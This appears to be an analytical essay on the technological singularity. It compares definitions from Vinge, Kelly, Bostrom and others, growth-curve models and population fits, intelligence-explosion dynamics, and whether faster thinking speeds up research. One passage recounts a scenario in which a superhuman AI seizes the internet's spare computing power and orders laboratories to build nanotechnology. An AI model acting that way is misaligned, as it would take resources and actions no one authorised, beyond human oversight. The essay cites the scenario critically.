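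In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, a reply posted to the list the same day or soon after, den Otter (1998) pointed out that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it is a real event at a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away. He considered this definition more useful. He also rejected the comparison between people with and without the internet, since they belong to one species and share its basic traits, while a superintelligence would be completely alien. His definition avoids both arguments, because a moving horizon is a problem only for people who define the singularity by what they can foresee, and a curve without a special point is a problem only for those who define it by speed.

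### A change of level that nobody sees from inside

In his fourth argument, which he considered the most important, Kelly no longer denies that a great transition is coming. He expects a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation with new rules, but argues that people inside it can't perceive it.

Kelly asks the reader to imagine a brain forming as a few neurons become many and an alert mind appears. An outside observer would see something entirely new, but a single neuron, if it had a viewpoint, would only ever see a few more neurons than before. Only a mind can perceive the mind, so the new level is visible only from that level. Kelly thinks that language and writing arrived in this way. He retells a friend's joke in which people are sitting around a campfire 100,000 years ago and one of them suddenly notices that they are all talking. The others don't understand him and suspect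 he has been drinking. Kelly's friend Esther Dyson, a writer on technology, suggested waking up as an everyday example, because dreamers don't know that they could wake.

He therefore expected life over the following century to seem ordinary and continuous. The pace of life would quicken, which would distract people from the new rules. They would slowly realise that they had been perceiving in new ways for some time.

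An earlier version of the essay tells the campfire joke without comment. The later version adds that the scene could never happen, because singularities are visible only in retrospect. The joke supports only the weaker claim that most people might miss such a change, since its humor depends on one person noticing it.

Kurzweil's reply barely addresses this argument, perhaps because he partly agrees with it. He too thinks the change will be smooth, but his whole project assumes that people can foresee it well enough to predict when it will happen.

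The fourth argument is also hard to reconcile with the third. In the third, Kelly treats the singularity as an illusion created by how people draw charts, and by the end of the essay he calls it "meaningless". In the fourth, he writes that "the coming phase shift to another level is real". Both can be true only if "singularity" means a rate of change in the third argument and a reorganisation in the fourth.

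### Kelly in 2026

Kelly reposted the essay in early 2026 with a short preface. He wrote that he did so because people still believed they were in a technological singularity, which he called "an ongoing illusion". In his view, the singularity will always seem about to happen, even if the real shift has already passed, and so it "is always near, and never comes". The preface thus keeps both of the old meanings, that the singularity may have already passed and that it never comes, although they contradict each other.

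A reader named Michael pointed out this problem in a comment on the newsletter edition. He accepts that the argument works for smooth exponentials, where no point on the curve is special as a rate. But he objects that a phase transition is an abrupt change in the rules that coordinate a system, not in a rate, and that it happens while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. For example, if a pond loses heat at a steady rate, the graph of heat lost is a straight line with no special point, yet the surface still freezes.

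Kelly told Michael he was right. He said the older idea of a singularity was about a phase transition, like the horizon of a black hole, and that people then confused it with the intelligence explosion, which was only one way to reach such a transition. He admitted to the same confusion and thought it better to separate the two. He also fully agreed that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the AI enthusiasts' singularity.

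This concession limits Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near to singularities defined by speed. It also weakens the comfort that some readers took from the essay, including one who had just thanked him for easing fears about the future. The event that Kelly thinks could come any day would be the singularity under the phase-transition definition in Sandberg's list.

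## Must a singularity involve minds greater than human

A transition could reorganise the world without making anyone or anything cleverer. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom considered a world with mature nanotechnology, including a nearly general assembler, but no superintelligence. He expected very fast technological progress by the standards of the time, but not a singularity, because somebody would still have to find the arrangement of atoms that makes a working engine or a safe medical implant, which is a huge job for complex machines. He guessed that it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things.

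This is a demanding standard, since no economy has ever replaced most of its manufacturing within several years. Bostrom was comparing this world with one that had both superintelligence and nanotechnology, where he thought the whole Earth might become a giant computer within days. He also allowed that superintelligence without nanotechnology might be enough for a singularity, especially if experience and thought are important features of the world. Someone who counts hunger and death among those features could make the same argument for nanofactories.

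Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity, but he thought that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Bostrom had predicted only that progress would be too slow to deserve the name. Both could be right if a few fast years came first, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect the levelling off, and Vinge pointed to Gunther Stent to support it.

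### Stent's golden age

In *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969), the Berkeley molecular biologist Stent argued that progress had been accelerating for millennia and would soon stop. Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbruck each set out his argument in a review. Stent thought that progress came from people with a strong will to control the world around them, whom he called Faustian. In his view, insecurity produces such people, because someone who might starve needs power over events. But their success makes life secure, and children who grow up in security want that power less, so progress weakens the will that drives it.

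He also thought the arts and sciences were nearing their limits. Artists had dropped one rule after another until none were left. Chemistry and biology had few deep problems left. Physics had no natural end, but it was becoming too expensive, and physicists were less and less sure what they were looking for. Mathematics had no end either, though people might not have evolved brains that could handle its future problems. If humanity avoided war, most people would live in comfort without ambition, rather as Stent imagined life in Polynesia, while the few remaining Faustians kept the economy running. He saw the first signs of this change in the hippies around his laboratory.

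Delbruck found much of this persuasive. Dickerson objected that people had already been through something similar when they took up farming. A hunter of that time might have predicted that anyone with a full grain store would spend the rest of the day idle. A few probably did, but the surplus also supported full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed. Dickerson also complained that Stent had declared chemistry and biology finished because their subject matter was finite, and physics finished because its subject matter was infinite.

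Vinge adopted Stent's outcome, an end to progress, but explained it differently. Stent's people no longer care enough to go on, while Vinge's can't manage the complexity. A war or a famine might restart progress in Stent's world, but it wouldn't make Vinge's engineers better at designing complex systems. A greater mind would help in Vinge's world, and Stent seems to have thought it would help in his own too, since Vinge noted in 1993 that Stent had explicitly named transhuman intelligence as something that would break his projections.

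Vinge does not count plenty or a life of several centuries as a singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he returned to the golden age as the most hopeful of three futures without one. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, the population would settle at around three billion, everyone would have a high standard of living, and people would have thousands of years to catch up on insights they had missed in the rush. Vinge also recommended research into longer lives, and imagined people who expected to be alive in 500 years.

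### The case for the broader use

The broader use of the word has an early precedent in von Neumann's remark, which was about the end of human affairs as we know them and did not mention a superior mind. In 1998, Vinge accepted that people could reasonably apply the word to several kinds of technical progress, and he named von Neumann's remark as the first such use he knew of. He said he limited his own use to one kind.

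Another argument against requiring superhuman minds is that other technologies might disrupt ordinary life more, at least at first, than a machine that outthinks everybody. If factories made almost everything for almost nothing, people would have much less reason to work for wages, trade or steal. If nobody died of old age, inheritance, retirement and the replacement of one generation by the next would stop working as they do now.

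Some early readers of Drexler went further. An editorial in the computer magazine Compute! (1987) suggested that replicators could "supplant all human endeavor". But the same passage also describes artificial thinking far deeper and faster than ours, and most of the supplanting depends on that. Without it, a replicator could make any chair, but people would still have to design the chair and decide who gets scarce things such as beachfront land.

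One objection to the broad use is that it makes singularities rather common, since farming and industry also ended human affairs as people had known them. Vinge (2010) said that the singularity would differ in kind from both, because the most intelligent players afterwards would be beyond us. Dickerson's review suggests another reply to the objection. He observed that changes in the way people lived reached only a minority between the beginning of farming and the scientific revolution. As late as 1700, most people even in Europe were peasants whose lives would not have seemed strange to an early farmer. If a singularity has to change how most of humanity lives, there have been only two candidates in about 11,000 years, and the second is arguably still going on. That is rare enough for the word to be useful, but this definition leaves out Vinge's criterion, since humans were still the most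 intelligent creatures after both.

The end of death is a weaker example than the end of scarcity. Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind of fixed capacity can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. Anyone who wanted to live much longer would have to become something greater. If he is right, people could live for thousands of years without superhuman minds, but not indefinitely.

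Superhuman minds could also exist without disrupting ordinary human life. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in the 1998 discussion that superintelligent machines might not compete with people, much as humans and bacteria can both be said to dominate the Earth. Vinge found this plausible. He added that people might mistake such a mind for a force of nature, or that it might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where it could process data faster.

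### How much of this is about words?

Bostrom's question about what to call a future that fits only part of Vinge's description works just as well for greater minds.

| What happens | A singularity in Vinge's sense? | In von Neumann's? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying factories make goods almost free, and nobody gets cleverer | No | Yes |
| Medicine ends ageing, and nobody gets cleverer | No | Yes |
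| Emulated people run 1,000 times faster than we do, with no other improvement | In a weak form | Yes |
| Superhuman minds appear and leave us alone | Yes | No |

Two people could agree on everything that happened in each row and still disagree about the answers, so this part of the dispute is about words. Vinge's 1993 essay was unclear about the third row. In a September 1998 message to a mailing list, he explained that uploads who only ran faster would not become much greater within themselves, but that "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist".

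After that message, Hanson gave up on a focused discussion of Vinge's concept. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had strong opinions about how soon and how fast, but they weren't part of the concept. This is still a usable definition, because it specifies one cause and leaves the speed and the consequences open to debate.

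Several people in the 1998 discussion wanted a different word. Peter McCluskey thought the mathematical overtones of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden jump, and proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it didn't suggest that anything became infinite, though he saw it might sound religious. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had already called the event "the Spike" in a book of that name. Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

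These names would not have settled the argument, because each fits one side better. "Transcendence" implies that somebody becomes greater than human, which excludes a world of cheap goods and ordinary people. "Spike" describes only the shape of a curve, so nanofactories could qualify. "Surge" was a rival forecast by Max More. He expected superintelligence to arrive, but thought it would have to work with slower people and companies. He therefore thought progress would speed up without a sudden break, and that greater minds alone would not produce a singularity.

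Either definition is fine if the writer says which one they mean. The narrow one is probably more useful today, because minds greater than human raise questions about control that cheap goods don't. It is a mistake to argue for one kind of singularity and then claim the consequences of the other, for example by predicting nanofactories and concluding that nobody can know what comes next.

### Which technology leads to which

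Whether one route leads to another is a question of fact. Bostrom believed in 1998 that either nanotechnology or superintelligence would fairly soon produce the other. He reasoned that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and that assemblers would build computers more powerful than the brain. Researchers could then run neural networks or evolved programs on those computers until something intelligent emerged, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved too hard, they could upload outstanding people and speed them up, but if uploading also failed, the singularity would be delayed.

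| Starting point | What it could lead to | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblers | Computers more powerful than the brain | Ordinary chip factories supplied powerful computers without assemblers |
| Powerful computers | AI | This happened, mainly through neural networks |
| Powerful computers and brain scans | Emulated people | Researchers lack much of the data, and the hardware is expensive |
| AI | Assemblers, emulations, better implants and better embryo selection | AI helps to design proteins, map brains and decode speech |

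Bostrom was right to prefer neural networks, but building assemblers first proved unnecessary. Conventional chips improved enough for the networks to work while assemblers were still only a proposal.

Few people in the 1990s were confident about the order. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century, but he considered it an open question whether nanotechnology would come sooner. Hanson worked out what would happen if uploads came first. In his 1998 message, Vinge ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while calling any such bet foolish:

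1. A very sudden singularity through huge numbers of small networked devices.
2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which people and their technology become a single organism.

After these he wrote only an ellipsis, so AI as a separate project didn't make the list.

Vinge also suggested how to tell whether the second outcome was coming. If people kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, he would bet on failure. If they began to get results from powerful hardware with less predictable methods that were more like biology, he thought a singularity was likely. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe as animals. Today's leading AI systems fit his description of the less predictable methods fairly well, since their makers train them and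 then test them to find out what they can do.

Twenty years after its first conference, the Foresight Institute was still calling the choice between nanotechnology and AI a "perennial question". A post from around 2009 predicted that AI would come first, and so far that order has held. Another Foresight Institute essay pointed out that people roughly knew what a self-extending factory would look like, while nobody knew how to get a mind to extend itself, which makes AI's lead more surprising. The essay gave two likely reasons for AI to advance faster. Cheap computers would let many more people experiment, and AI would attract money as it became useful. A partly working assembler would be harder to sell than a partly capable AI.

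### Do the other routes now run through AI?

AI is so far ahead of the other routes to a singularity that any of them would probably depend on it. In a modest sense they already do, because researchers in every one of those fields use AI. A bolder claim is that superhuman AI will exist before anyone builds an assembler, emulates a person or greatly enhances one. Current use of AI doesn't imply this, because software that designs proteins could help chemists develop assemblers without being anything like a general mind.

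This possibility also weakens Bostrom's argument about design. The Foresight Institute post gives the example of a program its author wrote in the 1990s, which designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should carry out. The program was part of an AI project, but people were already starting to call such tools "design automation". Enough of these tools could remove the design bottleneck one piece at a time. People would then argue about words again, this time over whether a collection of tools that together design better than all human engineers is a superintelligence.

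If the other routes do depend on AI, a singularity of Vinge's kind is less certain than the number of routes suggests. Vinge said in 2010 that one of the strongest arguments for the singularity was the broad range of projects that might lead to it. Suppose there are four routes and each has a 30% chance. If they are independent:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

But if the other three can succeed only when AI does, the chance is still just 30%. Vinge described part of this dependence in his 2007 talk, where he said that if AI failed, other technologies such as general assemblers would fail too. In that case, the world of nanotechnology without superintelligence that he had discussed with Bostrom might never exist.

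This inference could fail in several ways. AI might stop improving while it is still only a good assistant, which would give the slower routes time to catch up, though researchers pursuing them would still use it. Governments might restrict AI but not the other routes. A limit on large collections of chips would probably slow emulation too, but it would hardly affect embryo selection. Chemists might also find a simple self-copying machine by ordinary experiment, although nobody seems close to that.

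AI might also arrive first without the other technologies following soon afterwards. The Foresight Institute essay expected AI engineers to shorten the stage between the first laboratory nanomachines and useful products, which is mostly design work. But getting the first machines to work takes experiments, and scanning a brain or raising a child would still take time, however clever the software is. Superhuman AI could therefore meet Vinge's definition years before anyone had a nanofactory or an upload. Abundance without greater minds now seems most likely if AI becomes good enough to design and run self-copying factories and then stops improving.

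## Does the growth curve have a special point?

Kelly's claim that no date on the curve is special depends on what kind of curve it is. One equation covers the main possibilities, and Sandberg uses it to compare models of growing knowledge:

*X*′ = *g* × *X*^φ

Here *X* is whatever is growing, such as population, knowledge or output. *X*′ is how much *X* gains per year, and *g* sets the overall pace. The exponent φ measures how strongly the current *X* speeds up further growth.

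- If φ is below 1, doubling *X* less than doubles the yearly gain. *X* keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows.
- If φ is exactly 1, the percentage rate never changes, and growth is exponential.
- If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises with *X*, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Suppose *X* starts at 1 and *g* is 0.02 a year, so growth begins at 2% a year whatever φ is. The table shows how many years *X* takes to reach each level.

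| φ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 100 | 183 | 3,100 | Never |
| 1 | 35 | 69 | 104 | 347 | Never |
| 1.5 | 29 | 50 | 65 | 97 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 49.95 | 50 |

At φ = 1, *X* doubles every 35 years for ever, and Kelly is right that each doubling looks like the last. When φ is above 1, a viewer can calculate the time left:

years left = 1 / ((φ − 1) × current growth rate)

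At φ = 2, someone in year 25 measures growth of 4% and finds that 25 years remain before the singularity. Someone in year 40 measures 10% and finds that 10 years remain. Both calculate the same date, year 50, so the date doesn't change as time passes, and Kelly's argument fails for this kind of growth.

When φ is below 1, the formula also has a special date, but it is in the past. At φ = 0.5, the formula puts *X* at zero 100 years before the start. Sandberg describes a paper that rules out any formula in which knowledge begins at a finite date or becomes infinite at one, which leaves only φ = 1. He objects that a formula doesn't have to hold for all time. One that ends in infinity may still describe growth well until something it leaves out becomes important.

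### What happens before infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, discusses three limits of such formulas. They assume that every gain feeds back into growth immediately, which is nearly true at 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour. They keep the shares of output that people consume and invest roughly fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour in such a strange economy. They also leave out the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When Roodman simulated an economy that damages its own natural resources, output shot upwards and then fell to zero.

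Growth must therefore leave the curve before the date of infinity, whether by levelling off, collapsing or changing into something else. How close it gets to that date depends on how much the process can grow. At φ = 2, a process that can grow only fivefold leaves the curve ten years before the date, after little more than two doublings, while one that can grow a thousandfold stays on it until less than three weeks before.

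Financial markets supply many examples of growth curves whose special point is a crash. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that prices often grow faster than exponentially, usually because buyers are copying one another in a bubble. It cites a model that, applied to past share prices, identified the bubbles that ended in October 1987 and early 2000.

### Counting people

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their φ was almost exactly 2, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They named the day, Friday 13 November, mostly as a joke. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but they suggested that larger numbers of people might improve everyone's chances because people can communicate and cooperate.

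They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the same date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Neither could have calculated such a date from an exponential curve.

The day passed last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Comparing the 1960 formula with the population figures Roodman compiled shows where the formula failed.

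| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion | 12.6% | 1.1% |

Percentage growth stopped rising around 1970 and soon dropped below the formula's prediction. The total population was already above its predicted level, so it took another twenty years to fall below it. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the population's departure from the formula to around 2000.

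The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in 1993. In Sandberg's version, it works like this:

1. Output depends on technology and the number of workers, but each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population grows until output per person is only enough to live on, so better technology produces more people and not richer ones.
3. More people have more ideas, and new ideas build on old ones, so the percentage growth of technology is proportional to population.
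4. The percentage growth of population is then also proportional to population, which means that φ = 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. By Roodman's account, his results correspond to a φ of 2.0 to 2.2.

Extra output no longer leads to extra people, because people in richer countries have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that it is therefore unsurprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. If new ideas get harder and harder to find, even steady growth requires an ever larger population. Growth could accelerate again if extra output again produced more people to come up with ideas.

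AI could take the place of those people, because better software lets the same computers do more research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, works out the exponent for software that does its own research on a fixed stock of chips:

φ = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for software is, in effect, λ divided by β, and its range is wide enough that φ could be above or below 1.

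### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponentials. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. He adds the exponentials together, so all of them are present from the beginning. An activity that starts tiny but grows fast makes no visible difference for a long time and then overtakes everything else.

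φ is 1 within each era, so someone in the middle of the farming age could have made Kelly's argument and been right. The special points are the changes from one era to the next. The first change made growth about 280 times faster and the second about 60 times. If another change fell within that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Roodman notes that Hanson himself suggested a doubling time measured in days. Two earlier changes are very little evidence for the size of a third, and they say even less about its cause.

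Population figures also suggest that φ has not been constant. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that population at first grew exponentially, at a rate equivalent to doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth gradually sped up and began to follow a hyperbolic curve only around 1700. A smooth curve and a series of steps can look very similar here, because growth is faster than exponential during the switch from a slow exponential to a fast one.

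### A date that keeps moving

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted world output as well as population. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so that an early epidemic, for example, could delay everything after it. His preferred version uses data from 10,000 BCE onwards and gives a φ of about 1.55. Half of its simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, and practically all do eventually. The model usually predicts each past figure quite well from the one before it.

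Roodman's model fits the recent past much less well. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted, and since 1960 growth has fallen increasingly short of its predictions. At the level of output in 2019, Roodman's estimates imply growth of about 7% a year, but the world economy grew by about 3%. The predicted date of the explosion was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. After nineteen years the singularity was only three years nearer, which roughly fits Kelly's "always near", though not for the reason he gave.

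The early data are also weak. Roodman interpolated most of the figures for income per person before 1500 from a few estimates, so the output series for that period largely follows population. To check whether errors in the old figures mattered, he shifted them all up or down according to how uncertain they were. That moved the date only to 2043 or 2050, a far smaller effect than the choice of what to measure has.

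| What the curve follows | Fitted by | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population up to 1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 |
| Population, hyperbolic since about 1700 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | Roodman | 2175 |
| World output, four versions | Roodman | 2041, 2047, 2060 or 2073 |
| World output per person | Roodman | 2028 |
| French output per person | Roodman | 2065 |

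The four dates for world output come from datasets that differ only in whether they begin a million years ago or in 10,000 BCE, and whether they include every year since 1950 or one year in ten. For population, *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve ending around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, shows how little a precise date can mean. Its author fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, including test scores and the price of running models. Straight lines fitted four of them better. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI curved towards a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the program returned the latest date in its search range. When a reader found three wrong test scores, the author corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond,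 because the scores did not affect it.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. When a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy only rises to 100%.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. He argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, because it requires φ to be exactly 1. Economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that something, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. Yet output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The warning is reasonable, but those two centuries are by far the best-measured part of the record, and they don't show the acceleration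 his curve requires.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a mechanism that could produce a singularity instead of extending a growth curve. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Cheap computing can't produce that by itself, because people also need food and other physical goods, and making things takes labour, energy and materials. Reaching such growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace these other inputs.

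Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, cheap computing makes up a shrinking share of production costs, and the inputs that are still scarce limit growth. If it is above 1, producers shift so heavily towards computing that its share of the economy rises. Since the economy also produces computers, growth then speeds up without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10% a year, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

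Nordhaus applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it reaches the critical level only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but the critical level is over a century away |
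| Official figures are hiding a productivity boom | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The critical level is a share of 80%, when growth in his simulation passes 20% a year. He got the two distant dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, which he called a primitive exercise for the income share. If Hanson is right, we could learn little from such trends, because a new way of growing stays too small to notice until shortly before it takes over.

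Ordinary growth rates don't rule out a hyperbolic curve either. In the example with φ = 2, growth is still only 4% a year at the halfway point and passes 20% five years before the formula reaches infinity.

### The time round the loop

Another weakness of the growth equation, which matters most for AI, is that it treats feedback as instant. An AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

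If each generation takes a year and squares the ability of the one before, ability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles in less and less time but remains finite in every year, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date. A true singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Generations of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would all fit within two years, but generations of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on don't shorten fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. If generations do shorten fast enough, even adding the same fixed amount of ability each time produces a singularity.

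Engineers probably can't shorten the loop indefinitely. Better ways of training a model take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades to develop. People or AI systems can improve the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

If the generation time stops shrinking and each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. According to the paper, an intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as machines take over the research, return to exponential growth at machine speed, and finally plateau. Kelly's argument would hold during both exponential periods, but the acceleration between them would be a special period even though nothing became infinite.

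Measurements taken during the acceleration would not show how far it would go. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% are compatible with both a true singularity and growth that never reaches one. The paper therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

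## Does faster thinking by itself speed up progress?

The AI, amplification and uploading versions of the singularity all assume that better or faster minds would make everything else progress faster. Speed is the easiest part of this assumption to examine, because a faster mind is otherwise unchanged. An emulated engineer running 1,000 times faster than a human would have the same talents and much more time to use them.

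### The fast dog

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of its own time. Speed only gives a mind more of the thoughts it can already have. If a dog can't do algebra, speeding up its mind won't change that, and people too may lack some ability that the next great discovery requires.

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Max More thought that a very fast machine mind of human-level ability would still have a limited imagination and struggle with long chains of reasoning. Human scientists hadn't worked out how to make a higher kind of intelligence, even with a whole community to share the thinking, and he saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better.

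The comparison with dogs overlooks people's ability to write down what they learn and build on it. A dog born today starts with about as much knowledge as one born a thousand years ago. Human brains have hardly changed in that time, but physics and medicine have advanced enormously. Hanson similarly argued in the same discussion that people have language and abstract thought, and that groups of them manage systems too complex for any one member. So a thousand years of human thinking would probably achieve a great deal if the thinker stayed sane. Vinge expected a human-level mind running a million times faster to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the mind itself.

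### Waiting for the world

More also argued that a fast mind would have to wait for experimental results, money, and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, and even millions working together would bring quick improvements but no sudden break. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity noticeably rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it "would be ever so much safer".

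Kelly argued against thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on The Technium. His main target was a Singularity Institute scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins by courier that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly thought very little would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, he argued, because the papers don't contain the necessary data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He agreed that AI would speed up science, but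 he didn't expect instant discoveries.

Protein folding has since become a good test of this argument, and the result is mixed. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, and it can now do in minutes what used to take a laboratory months or years. But it can replace many experiments only because it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

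Vinge's deeper reason for expecting speed to matter was that he saw progress as a matter of running simulations. Natural selection has to test designs in the real world, but humans can ask "what if?" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would bring a similar leap. Kelly replied that somebody has to check a simulated cell against real cells, and faster thinking doesn't speed those up. That is true, but one set of checks can support many simulations. Engineers no longer build a trial bridge for each design, because they trust the equations. The simulation argument is therefore strong where scientists already have reliable models, and weak for problems such as ageing, where they don't.

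*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. One machine it describes tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Smaller experiments can also be quicker. A physicist could drop a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times in the time it takes to drop one weight from a tower.

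The essay also argues that thinkers can miss discoveries for centuries even when they have the materials to make them. People had lenses more than 2,000 years before they had microscopes. To show how little data a good mind needs, the essay cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a 42-pixel picture. But those people had seen Napoleon before and, like AlphaFold, needed little new data because they had already learned from plenty.

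Unlike speed, copying helps by adding workers. If one AI system learns to do a job 10% better, its owner can replace the others with copies of it. Copies can also supervise thousands of experiments at once, although they may all overlook the same mistake. *Think Twice* offers the Second World War as a precedent, with a guess that invention went three or four times faster than before. Scientists' brains didn't work any faster during the war, but governments gave them more money and colleagues, so the example supports More's view of what holds research back as much as it supports the reply to Kelly.

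A short calculation shows how much these replies matter. Suppose that thinking takes up 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other 40%. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster:

new time = 0.4 + 0.6/1,000 = 0.4006 of the old time

The project finishes about 2.5 times sooner.

| What changes | Time left | How much sooner the project finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking 10 times faster | 46% | 2.2 times |
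| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 40.06% | 2.5 times |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, half the waiting | 20.06% | 5 times |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, a tenth of the waiting | 4.06% | 25 times |

Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further hardly helps. Almost all the remaining gain comes from running fewer experiments, shortening them, or running more of them at once. Good thinking can also reduce the time spent waiting for results, by picking the right experiment first, but that takes judgement as well as speed.

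### Do ideas get harder to find?

Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that people make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder. This would apply even if nobody had to wait for experiments. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet chips weren't improving any faster, because designing them had become harder too. Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from a higher growth rate. If everyone suddenly thinks twice as fast, some kinds of work become cheaper and the world's output jumps once, but growth can then return to its old rate.

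In a message that September, Hanson also pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, replied that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. That was a reasonable defence in 1998, but it gets weaker as AI takes over more of the thinking.

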